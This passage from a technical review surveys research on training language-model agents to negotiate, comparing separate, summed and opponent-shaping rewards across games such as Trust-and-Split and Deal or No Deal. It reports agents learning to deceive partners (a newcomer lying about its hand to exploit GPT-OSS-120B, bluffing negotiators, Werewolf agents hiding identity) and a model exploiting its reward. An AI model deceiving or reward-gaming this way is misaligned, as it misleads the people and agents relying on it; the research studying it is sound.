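The calculation above covers a single round. Piche and colleagues chose three games that each last ten rounds, so a player can respond to what its partner did in earlier rounds.

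The simplest game is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The researchers never named it and called the two actions A and B, so that the models couldn't just repeat what they had read about it. The next game, *Split No-Comm*, is the division of hats, books and balls from the first section. Both players see all the values and make their claims without talking.

*Trust-and-Split*, the bluffing game from the first section, adds conversation. A round goes as follows:

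1. The program deals each player a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. There are ten coins to divide. They are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other, but neither player knows the other's hand.
2. Each player sends one message, with no restrictions on what it says. The player who starts changes every round.
3. Both players claim a number of coins at the same time.
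4. The program divides the coins by the same rule as in *Split No-Comm*, in proportion to the claims if they add up to more than ten.
5. The program reveals the hands and the claims, and the next round begins.

If both players claim everything, they get five coins each. One scores 50 and the other 5, so over many rounds each averages 27.5. If the player with the losing hand always admits it and claims nothing, the scores are 100 and 0, and each averages 50.

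The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights each, using self-play and separate rewards. Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them were more cooperative at the start of training than at the end. In the two dividing games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players and then fell back, while Llama and Gemma went directly from poor play to greedy play.

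The detailed comparison used one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight independent runs of each training method. The trained models then played 256 games per run.

### What each reward taught

In *Trust-and-Split*, speakers trained on separate rewards averaged 27.5 points a round with each other, which is exactly the score when both are greedy. Speakers trained on the summed reward averaged 49.9, almost the maximum.

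The greedy speakers usually told each other their hands truthfully and then claimed all the coins anyway. Within a round, claiming more never lowers a player's own score, whichever hand it holds, so a greedy partner will ignore the message. The speaker's score is therefore the same whether it lies or tells the truth.

The speakers trained on the summed reward did use the messages, since the pair can't average close to 50 unless the coins go to the right player nearly every time. In other games, a high joint score is weaker evidence of cooperation. In one of Mao and Perrault's games, a cooking task with a shared team reward, training produced a high score with one agent working and the other idle when the kitchen let one agent do everything. A high score was proof of work by both agents only in a kitchen that forced them to hand things to each other.

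The cooperators did badly when Piche and colleagues paired them with the greedy speakers, averaging 17.5 points to the greedy speakers' 50.6. A player who claims all ten coins whenever it has the winning hand gets at least five of them in those rounds, and so would average at least 25 points. The cooperators must therefore have claimed fewer than ten in some rounds where they had the winning hand and the coins were worth more to them.

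Duque and colleagues had already found the same pattern in small neural networks that made numerical offers instead of talking. The networks trained on summed rewards did well together but never learned to retaliate when networks trained on their own rewards exploited them.

The weighted prisoner's dilemma explains why. At w = 1, cooperating is the better reply even to a defector, because the pair gets 5 points in total instead of 2. Retaliation lowers the total, so a summed reward discourages it. The cooperators also trained only with partners who were learning the same cooperative behaviour, so they had little chance to learn how to handle a greedy one.

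### Exploitability and the best-response test

Exploitability is how much a self-interested partner can gain at a trained speaker's expense. In *Trust-and-Split*, the partner of a summed-reward speaker averages 49.9 points when it cooperates and 50.6 when it is greedy. Greed gains the partner only 0.7 points but lowers the speaker's average by 32.4.

Those greedy speakers had trained only with each other, so a partner trained against the cooperators might exploit them further. In a best-response test, the researcher looks for such a partner by freezing the trained speaker's weights and training a newcomer against it, rewarding the newcomer only for its own score. If the newcomer's score rises while the frozen speaker's falls, the frozen speaker is exploitable. If the newcomer learns to cooperate, cooperation was the highest-scoring behaviour it found. The test can't prove that a speaker is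 safe, because a longer or better search might find a weakness.

Piche and colleagues applied the test to GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model much larger than the newcomer, with GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the newcomer began to exploit it, and the gap kept growing. Here the newcomer did learn to deceive. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that the larger model should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the published example, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not address the possibility that its partner was misleading it.

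The newcomer had the same kind of separate reward as the greedy speakers who told the truth. It probably behaved differently because of its partner, since lying helps a speaker only when the listener acts on what it hears. Separate rewards reinforce deception wherever it works, but they don't teach it in every setting.

A test against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, gave a similar result after about 150 steps, though the researchers could afford only one run. Both opponents were using little reasoning, which may have made them easier to fool. But later evidence suggests that stronger models are vulnerable too. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a negotiator with 30 billion weights, trained on economic rewards, that more than doubled the surplus extracted by much larger models, including GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting.

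### Advantage Alignment

To do well in both tests, a speaker has to cooperate with cooperators and stop cooperating with exploiters. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the partner's previous move.

Simply telling a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues found that such instructions did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where it is less obvious what counts as cooperation. They used Advantage Alignment instead, a training rule that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks.

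Under this rule, Speaker 1 tries to raise its own score and assumes that its partner does the same. It assumes the partner picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the partner's expected score after that action and β sets how strongly the partner responds to differences in Q. Speaker 1 can therefore influence the partner's choices by changing what they lead to. If it rewards concessions later on, the Q of conceding rises and the partner concedes more often.

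When Duque and colleagues include this influence in the gradient of speaker 1's own score, an extra term appears. After some rearranging, the weight on speaker 1's words at turn t becomes

A₁(t) + βγ · [ Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ · A₁(k) ] · A₂(t)

The first part, A₁(t), is the ordinary separate reward. The last factor, A₂(t), is the partner's advantage, the term that a summed reward adds. The brackets contain the sum of speaker 1's advantages over the earlier turns, with recent turns counting most. This sum is positive if the conversation has been going well for speaker 1 and negative if it has been going badly. β now sets the strength of the whole extra term, and at β = 0 only the separate reward is left.

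The bracket and its multiplier together weight the partner's advantage, as the fixed weight w does in the prisoner's dilemma, but this weight changes with how the partner has behaved. Suppose speaker 1 can make a concession in round 3 that has an advantage of −0.1 for itself and +0.5 for its partner. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If speaker 1's advantages in the first two rounds were +0.2 and +0.3, the bracket is 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.432, and the weight on the partner's advantage is 0.9 × 0.432 ≈ 0.39. If they were −0.2 and −0.3, the weight is −0.39.

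| Earlier rounds | Separate reward | Summed reward | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went well for speaker 1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.09 |
| Went badly for speaker 1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.29 |

The separate reward always discourages the concession, while the summed reward always encourages it. Advantage Alignment encourages the concession if the partner has treated the agent well and discourages it if the partner has treated the agent badly. Its extra term also makes an action that hurts the partner less likely after good treatment and more likely after bad treatment.

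### How the three kinds of training compare

The table below shows the results for *Trust-and-Split*. Each cell gives the row speaker's average score when it plays with the column speaker.

| Speaker's training | Partner: separate reward | Partner: summed reward | Partner: Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

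If two designers can choose only between separate and summed rewards, their choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Both do well if both choose the summed reward, but each scores higher by choosing the separate reward, whatever the other does. If Advantage Alignment is also an option, a designer whose speaker will face one trained with it does best, on these averages, to use it too. Two separately rewarded speakers are still a stable pair, because a designer who switched alone would score 26.2 instead of 27.5.

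Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The average of 41.6 has a standard deviation of 8.5 because two of the eight runs turned greedy. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, much closer to the summed reward's 49.9.

The results in *Split No-Comm* were similar. Speakers trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 109.8 when playing each other, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. Against a program that always claimed everything, they scored 82.0 and the program scored 86.5. A program that always cooperated scored 68.3 against the same greedy program, which scored 141.7. In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment speakers cooperated with each other and lost slightly to defectors, mainly because they cooperated in the first round.

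However, they weren't purely reciprocal. Paired with the program that always cooperated in *Split No-Comm*, they took 134 points and left it 102.7. They also took more than their share from the summed-reward speakers in the table. This follows from the rule's starting point, because a partner who concedes whatever happens doesn't need to be rewarded for it.

Piche and colleagues then ran the best-response test with eight newcomers against speakers trained with Advantage Alignment. Unlike the newcomers that faced GPT-OSS-120B, these learned to cooperate, because they found no strategy with a higher reward. This is stronger evidence than the matches with ready-made greedy partners, since the newcomers had a whole training run to look for weaknesses.

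### What the method depends on

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, and trained each version in three new runs. The scores below are averages per round in self-play.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | *Split No-Comm* | *Trust-and-Split* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No stored earlier partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison within groups of matching games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
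| No Advantage Alignment term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games. Without it, every run became greedy, even though the speakers still practised with stored earlier versions of themselves. Practising with those earlier versions mattered in *Split No-Comm*. In *Trust-and-Split*, it mattered that each game was compared only with others that began from the same random deal, because luck with the hands otherwise hides the effect of what a speaker says. This comparison made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no random deals.

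If the strength β is too small, speakers become greedy. If it is too large, a speaker can raise the extra term by driving its own advantages down, and its behaviour is still reinforced because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably avoided greed in each game, from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in *Trust-and-Split*.

Even so, two of the eight *Trust-and-Split* runs turned greedy, and two *Split No-Comm* runs stayed at the greedy score. The researchers report that in the failed runs the probabilities used for training drifted away from those of the system generating the text, which led to bad updates and replies in the wrong format. A proof by Duque and colleagues also gives a reason to expect some greedy runs. It shows that the extra term is zero wherever neither player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. This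 includes mutual greed, so the term does not move the players away from it once they have reached it.

All of the successful runs used Qwen-2.5 models. When Piche and colleagues tried Olmo 3, another open model with 7 billion weights, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Those runs reused the Qwen settings, so other settings might have worked. *Trust-and-Split* is also a narrow form of conversation. Each agent sends one message per round, and a program reveals every lie before the next round. Reciprocity would be harder to learn if agents rarely found out that they had been deceived.

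### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment is an opponent-shaping method, meaning that an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change its partner's. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA. An ordinary learner raises its own expected score, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as though the partner's weights θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA learner instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step the partner is about to take to improve its own score. Because that step depends on what the first agent does, the first agent can adjust its behaviour so that what the partner learns benefits the first agent.

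Foerster and colleagues tested this on very small policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners, who mostly defected. In an early check on exploitability, an agent that anticipated the LOLA learner's shaping did no better against it than another LOLA learner would have.

LOLA assumes that every partner is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA is also impractical for language models, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights. *LOQA* (2024) avoided simulating the partner's learning step by assuming that the partner favours the actions that earn it the most reward. Advantage Alignment kept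 that assumption and reduced the method to a change in the advantages.

Agents that shape each other for their own benefit can end up cooperating because each tries to extort the other, according to Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Against an ordinary learner, a shaping agent learns to extort by cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, while keeping most of the benefit. When two shaping agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating. LOLA agents that looked only a few learning steps ahead cooperated, but those that looked many steps ahead went back to trying to extort each other, and both did badly.

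An agent can also use shaping to exploit its partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one language model to shape another that was an ordinary learner. The shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10, although the partner could have scored 1 by always defecting. The same method helped both players in the Stag Hunt, a game in which the best result requires both to take a risk. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and an ordinary learner each averaged about 3.96. The models could only choose between fixed actions, so these results don't show how shaping would work through conversation.

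The latest work suggests that separate rewards can produce cooperation without any shaping term, if the partners are varied enough. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained small sequence models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each for its own payoff. Half of each model's games were against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. The models weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they learned to work it out during the game and adapt. Adapting made them open to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion again led to cooperation. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told each model who its partner was, the models went back to defecting.

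Piche and colleagues' greedy runs without the Advantage Alignment term also varied the partners, but only among earlier versions of the same model. These versions may be too similar to give a speaker any reason to work out which one it is talking to. Nobody has yet shown that random partners would have the same effect on a language model in conversation as they had on Weis and colleagues' much smaller models.

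## What happened when conversations were trained

The speakers in *Trust-and-Split* send one message each before they claim their coins. Other researchers have trained agents on longer exchanges, in which they make and refuse offers and argue until they agree or run out of turns. What these agents learned depended on the reward and on how readily their training partner conceded.

### Each speaker's own points

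Kwon and colleagues took their game of dividing books, hats and balls from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). In the original, two players chat in English about how to share five to seven items. Each then enters the deal it thinks they made, and both score zero if the entries differ.

Lewis and colleagues paid people to play the game online, collected 5,808 dialogues and trained a small neural network to imitate them. They then made two copies of the network and kept one fixed while the other talked to it in about 4,000 simulated conversations, learning from its own points alone. They kept one copy fixed because they had found that updating both made the dialogue drift away from human language. Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, later avoided this drift by training only the choice of what to say.

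The researchers also tried a planning method that needs no further training. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten replies, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the reply whose continuations give the agent the highest average score. The table gives average points, counting conversations that ended without a deal as zero.

| Agent | Points with the imitation model: agent, partner | Deals | Points with people: agent, person | Deals |
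|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 88% | 4.7, 5.8 | 77% |
| Trained on its own points | 7.1, 4.2 | 90% | 4.3, 5.0 | 67% |
| Planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 93% | 5.2, 5.4 | 72% |
| Training and planning | 8.3, 4.2 | 94% | 4.6, 4.2 | 57% |

Rewarding an agent for its own points raised its score by 1.7 points against the partner it had practised with, but lowered it by 0.4 points against people. Its deals with people earned it slightly more than the imitation model's did (6.4 points compared with 6.2), but it made fewer of them. Agents trained this way tended to repeat the same demand in new words. This worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

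The agents also bluffed. In one conversation, an agent that combined training with planning valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, including the books, which were worthless to it. When the person refused, it gave up the books and kept the hats. It scored 10 and the person scored 6. No other division would have given the pair a higher total, so a summed reward would also have reinforced the bluff.

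Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, blame the training partner for the poor results with people. About 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, so the partner, a model that imitates them, accepts almost anything. In one example, it gave up a hat worth 7 points to it and took two worthless books. An agent that trains with this partner has little chance to learn that refusing to compromise can lose the deal.

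To test this, they trained agents on the same game with two rewards and three partners. The "selfish" reward is the agent's own points. The "fair" reward is x − 0.75 · |x − y|, where x is the agent's points and y is the partner's. If the agent gets 10 points and the partner 6, the reward is 7, the same as for a deal that gives them 7 each. The partner was the imitation model, an agent already trained on the selfish reward, or an agent already trained on the fair reward, and its weights stayed fixed. Any conversation that reached 20 messages counted as no deal. About 100 people then negotiated with each of the six resulting agents:

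| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 10% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5% |

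Practice with a stubborn partner made the selfish agent less stubborn. If neither side concedes, the conversation reaches 20 messages and both get nothing, so the agent gains by giving way. It failed to reach a deal half as often as the agent that practised on the imitation model, and people earned about 1.5 points more with it. The agents' own points didn't differ significantly. Among agents with the fair reward, the choice of practice partner made little difference.

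This seems to contradict the results from *Trust-and-Split*, where speakers with separate rewards practised against greedy partners and stayed greedy. The rules probably explain the difference. In *Trust-and-Split*, two speakers who both claim everything still share the coins, so conceding to a greedy partner only loses points. In the game of books, hats and balls, two players who both hold out get nothing, so even a poor deal is better. A separate reward can therefore teach an agent to concede if deadlock scores worse than conceding and the training partner sometimes refuses.

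Kwon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about fixed partners. Their agent also became aggressive, repeating the same unfair proposals to its partner. They reduced this behavior by retraining the partner during the experiment on an expert model's replies to the agent's most unfamiliar moves.

Recent work uses the same kind of reward with language models. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a seller learns to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms against a fixed buyer that has no reward of its own. The seller receives its own score for a deal and a penalty for no deal, and the penalty is worse than the score for the worst possible contract. Any contract is therefore better for the seller than no deal. This discourages deadlock, but it also gives the seller no reason to refuse a terrible offer when time is running out.

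The 30-billion-parameter negotiator in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* progressed through four phases, from naive bargaining to skilled persuasion. It kept its advantage against stronger models not used in its training and against partners with hostile personas. This shows that an agent can learn to negotiate well from a reward for one side's economic result, but it offers little evidence of what the same agent would have learned from a joint reward.

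### Counting the partner's points

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, compared separate and summed rewards directly. Two small neural networks divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knows how much the other values each item. Depending on the version of the game, the agents can see each other's proposals, messages, both or neither. A proposal becomes binding when the other agent accepts it. The messages are what economists call cheap talk, because they don't commit the sender to anything. They are strings of symbols that have no meaning at first, so the agents have to develop meanings for them. The limit on turns varies at random between 4 and 10, because an agent that knew the limit could wait until the last turn and force a lopsided deal on the other.

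The table shows the average total as a share of the highest total possible:

| What the agents can see | Separate reward | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither messages nor proposals | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Messages only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Messages and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Messages alone helped only the agents with the summed reward. The researchers trained a separate network to guess these agents' private values from their messages. It guessed 81% of the second agent's values correctly, compared with 20% by chance, but only 26% of the first agent's. The second agent reported its values, and the first used them to find the best division of the items. Agents with separate rewards mostly repeated a single symbol and demanded every item.

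However, most of the gap between the two reward schemes appeared even without communication. It was 0.18 when the agents could see neither messages nor proposals, and 0.24 with messages. An agent with a summed reward loses nothing by letting its partner take an item the partner values more. Cao and colleagues point out that even a crude rule, such as one agent taking every item it values at all, might do surprisingly well.

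Agents with separate rewards could bargain when they saw each other's proposals. Each lowered its opening demand and ended with more than half of the points it could have earned. But they failed to use non-binding messages. Cao and colleagues suspected that repeating the game would help, because an agent could then punish a partner for misleading messages. In Piche and colleagues' later games, agents with separate rewards still acted greedily, even though the games repeat and *Trust-and-Split* reveals every lie after the round.

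The cooperative agents were also easy to exploit. In another experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten others, one or five of which had the summed reward. When the agent had a separate reward and could see only messages, it averaged at least 97% of its own maximum score against the cooperative members. These agents invented a code from nothing, whereas a language model already knows a language when it starts this training. Still, Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in language models trained on a summed reward.

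A reward can also take the partner into account without adding the two agents' scores together. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained pairs of agents to negotiate six contract clauses. Each clause is worth between −12 and 12 points to each agent, and an offer is a string of six zeros and ones showing which clauses it includes. A "selfish" agent's reward is its own points, scaled so that the maximum is 1. A "prosocial" agent also receives its own points, but only if both sides gain and the deal is Pareto-optimal; otherwise it receives −0.5. Both kinds of agent receive −0.5 if they reach no deal.

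The highest average total available was 1.40. The pairs did as follows after training together:

| Pair | Deals | Average scores | Total | Optimal deals, as a share of all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prosocial agents | 96% | 0.65 and 0.66 | 1.31 | 82% |
| Two selfish agents | 88% | 0.54 and 0.69 | 1.23 | 75% |
| Selfish and prosocial | 92% | 0.73 and 0.55 | 1.28 | 87% |

In the selfish pair, one agent learned to give way to the other, much as in the game of Chicken. The mixed pair, with one selfish and one prosocial agent, made optimal deals most often, because two prosocial agents sometimes agreed to a clause that lowered both their scores, which a selfish agent would refuse.

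The agents in each pair had also adapted to each other. When Sunder and colleagues matched a selfish agent from the selfish pair with the selfish agent from the mixed pair, the two agreed only 59% of the time and scored 0.48 and 0.42. Agents that score well with the partners they trained with can therefore do badly with new ones.

Next, 38 people played three rounds against each agent. The four agents had almost the same average scores, between 0.57 and 0.61. People averaged 0.62 and 0.57 against the two prosocial agents, but 0.44 and 0.39 against the two selfish ones. As in the experiment by Chawla and colleagues, an agent's training affected people's scores much more than its own. However, people earned a bonus for outscoring the agent, so some may have turned down deals that were good for both sides.

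Sunder and colleagues did use a summed reward for a fifth agent, which chose which of the other four would make the offer at each turn. It learned to start with selfish offers and become more generous later. Against people, it reached a deal 88% of the time, and the agent scored 0.57 to the person's 0.56. So a summed reward doesn't rule out a tough opening. But the agent could only switch between ready-made negotiators, and the researchers didn't train a comparison version rewarded only for its own points.

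### A separate score that includes the relationship

In *One Model, All Roles*, training with separate rewards produced compromise without a stubborn partner. Jiang and colleagues used self-play to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 3,200 SOTOPIA conversations between characters whose goals usually conflict. Each character had up to five turns.

When one character's gain is the other's loss, the scores of a model talking to itself may not rise even if it is improving. The researchers therefore had the trained model hold 100 conversations with the original, untrained one. The trained model did moderately better on the dimensions used in its reward and much better on several finer measures that the reward left out, above all compromise-seeking. In one scenario, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for apples and the buyer wants to pay $1.50. The trained model, playing the seller, offered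 $1.80 a pound for a bulk order and promised to arrange delivery.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model looks for common ground because the judge gives partial credit for a partly achieved goal. The score for the relationship should push in the same direction. An invented example shows how much each could matter. Suppose a compromise gives the seller 6 out of 10 for its goal and 3 for the relationship. If the seller holds out and wins, it gets 10 for its goal and −2 for the relationship. If it holds out and loses the sale, it gets 0 and −3. Its expected rewards are:

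| What the reward counts | Compromise | Hold out, 40% chance of winning | Hold out, 70% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, all or nothing | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Goal, with partial credit | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Goal with partial credit, plus relationship | 9 | 1.4 | 4.7 |

With an all-or-nothing goal, the seller should always hold out. Partial credit makes compromise the better choice when holding out is risky, and the relationship score makes it better whether or not holding out is risky. None of these goals requires the seller to consider the buyer's result.

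Two of the paper's findings fit this explanation. First, every model's scores for financial benefit stayed close to zero, so the dimension most likely to reward hard bargaining did little to separate good conversations from bad ones.

The other comes from Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team and the rest try to vote them out. Jiang and colleagues used the same method with a smaller model, but gave every member of the winning team 1 point and every loser 0, with a reduction for players eliminated early. This reward is joint within each team and zero-sum between the teams. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves that survived to the end hid their identity in 59% of cases, steered votes towards innocent villagers in 43%, and supported one another in 41%. The cooperation stayed within the team when the reward gave no points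 for good relations with the other side.

The scoring can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers also tested SOTOPIA-RL, an earlier model trained on the same dimensions but one reply at a time, and it showed smaller gains than Jiang's model. Both models had a reward that included the relationship, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps from practising whole conversations. Unlike the untrained model, Jiang's model also learned from example dialogues before reinforcement learning began, so some of its compromising may be imitation.

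The measurement also has a weakness, because GPT-5 both supplied the reward and scored the finer measures. It also had to screen out bad replies during training, since the model otherwise learned to exploit the reward. Partial credit and the relationship score probably explain why the model compromises, but this is unproven. A direct test would be to retrain the model with only an all-or-nothing goal score and see whether it still compromises.

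### One mark from an outside judge

*Learning to Negotiate* uses Collective Agency as its outside standard, meaning the continual growth of people's and AI systems' ability to act, alone and together. It has four aspects: knowledge, benevolence, power (the ability to carry out one's intentions) and vitality (the ability to adapt and endure). The judge is instructed to give high marks to plans that advance all four at once, and not to reward a compromise in which everyone loses a little.

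Anantaprayoon and colleagues had a language model write 1,100 dilemmas. In one, two patients need a hospital's last ventilator, and in another, a coworker keeps taking credit for shared ideas. They also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one who always wants the cheapest option and one who wants to spend heavily on quality. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a dilemma and a pair of personas. It gives one persona to the model in training and the other to a frozen copy of the model's current version.
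2. The two talk for up to seven rounds. After each round, a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether they have agreed on one concrete plan.
3. If they have, the model in training writes a summary of the plan, and GPT-4o-mini marks it from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. If they never agree, the mark is 0.
4. The program runs eight conversations for the same dilemma and personas. Each conversation's advantage is its mark minus the average mark of the eight, divided by their standard deviation.
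5. The program updates the model on the words of the dialogue, not on those of the summary, so that the model learns to negotiate better and not just to write better summaries.

For example, suppose one conversation fails and gets 0, and the other seven get 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. The failure has an advantage of −2.47, the best conversation +1.06, those marked 4 about +0.35, and the one marked 3 about −0.35. The failure has by far the largest effect, so training pushes the model strongly towards reaching some agreement.

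Failures were rare, occurring in about 3% of the training conversations. The model learned nothing from about a quarter of the conversations, because all eight conversations in their group had the same mark, which made the advantage zero.

On test dilemmas, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97% during training, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest mark in each group of eight rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest reached about 5 by the middle of training. Anantaprayoon and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned to avoid poor negotiations rather than to improve its best ones.

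The researchers then compared three models: the original, one trained through negotiation, and one trained alone on the same standard. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, compared pairs of final answers to 100 new conflicts. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded any verdict that changed with the order. The figures below are for answers generated with some randomness, as in training.

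| Comparison | Wins for conflict resolution | Wins for Collective Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained over original | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Negotiation-trained over trained alone | 72.8% | 51.4% |
| Trained alone over original | 41.8% | 58.0% |

The model trained alone scored better on Collective Agency than the original but worse at resolving conflicts. Its proposals often fitted the standard but were impractical. Part of the 72.8% win rate is therefore due to a weak opponent, and the 63.0% win rate is the better measure of improvement. When the models always chose the most probable next word, the corresponding rates were 67.7% and 57.1%.

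The comparison with the model trained alone doesn't isolate the effect of negotiating, because that model was trained on ordinary planning tasks, such as organising a family trip, and scored its own answers. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no ablation, which would have removed one part of the method at a time. The improvement could come from the negotiation, from training on dilemmas, or from comparing eight conversations at a time.

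The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another weak point. When GPT-5.2 re-marked 100 conversations, it gave the same mark as GPT-4o-mini in 28 cases, and the correlation between the two sets of marks was only 0.24. The researchers reply that only the ranking matters in training, and that conversations with higher marks from GPT-4o-mini also had higher marks from GPT-5.2 on average. But training ranks eight conversations about the same dilemma, and an average over 100 mixed conversations is weak evidence that the two judges would rank those eight alike.

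The most important gap for a designer is that nobody measured how well the plans satisfied each persona. In one test, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The negotiation-trained model proposed encouraging the client to confess to the authorities, and the judge praised this as a realistic synthesis. But if the client refuses, the prisoner stays in prison and only the first persona gets what it wanted.

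The faster agreements are ambiguous for the same reason. The researchers note that they may reflect premature compromise. The instructions also encourage agreement by telling each agent to consider the other's aims as well as its own. A model trained this way has had little practice with a partner that ignores its interests.

*Joint Training Optimization* (Wu and Hicke, 2025) reports an early attempt to train two separate models together, one playing a doctor and the other a patient. The models share a reward for matching a measured outcome of the conversation, E(τ), to a target set by a number, α. Here the outcome is how much the patient discloses. If the target is a guarded patient, a conversation in which the doctor learns little can score well, so the reward reflects what the designer wants rather than what either character wants. After several rounds of training, the conversations were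 closer to the target than the baseline's were, but the samples were small and the trend was noisy. The method could make simulated patients more realistic for training doctors, but it doesn't test whether a joint reward helps two speakers who want different things.

### Which studies compare the two rewards

Only one of the studies above compares the two rewards directly, with the same kind of agents in the same game:

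| Study | Trained on separate rewards? | Trained on a joint reward? | Form of the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Yes, for one side | No | English |
| Cao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, the sum | Invented symbols |
| Sunder and colleagues | Yes | Only one side, for the agent that switches negotiators | Zeros and ones |
| Chawla and colleagues | Yes, for one side | No | English |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Only within Werewolf teams | English |
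| Anantaprayoon and colleagues | No | Yes, an outside standard | English |
| Wu and Hicke | No | Yes, a shared target | Doctor–patient dialogue |

The "fair" and "prosocial" rewards are still separate rewards, because each agent receives its own score, which starts from its own points. They show what happens when a separate reward takes some account of the partner, but not what happens under a joint reward.

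Piche and colleagues' experiment is the other direct comparison and the only one of the two in natural language, but its speakers send just one message per round. Simply comparing results across the studies of longer conversations can't fill this gap. Jiang and colleagues' model compromised and Lewis and colleagues' model bargained hard, though both had separate rewards, but the two models also had different partners, scoring and starting models.

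The missing experiment would need few changes to the program that Jiang and colleagues used. The program already computes a score for each character, so a researcher could give both characters the sum and leave everything else as it is. Ideally, the researcher would run this twice, once with the full SOTOPIA score and once with the goal score alone.

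## Setting up the partner and dividing the credit

After choosing a reward, the designer still has to decide whether the partner learns too and, if the reward is joint, how to divide the credit for the result between the two speakers.

### A frozen partner

The simplest setup trains one speaker and keeps the partner's weights fixed. If the learner's score rises, the learner has become better at dealing with that partner. Training is stable, but the partner's habits determine what the learner picks up. Lewis and colleagues' agent learned to repeat its demands because its partner gave in, while one of Chawla and colleagues' selfish agents learned to compromise because its partner refused to give in. If the partner stands in for a human user, the learner can overfit to it. A frozen partner also can't learn to reciprocate, and a joint reward reinforces only the learner's words.

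Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, use a simple game to show how a fixed partner can discourage cooperation. On each turn, a player either contributes an unfinished idea or works alone. Working alone pays more at first, but once the players have contributed enough between them, both receive a higher reward. In a two-turn version, contributing is best for the learner when
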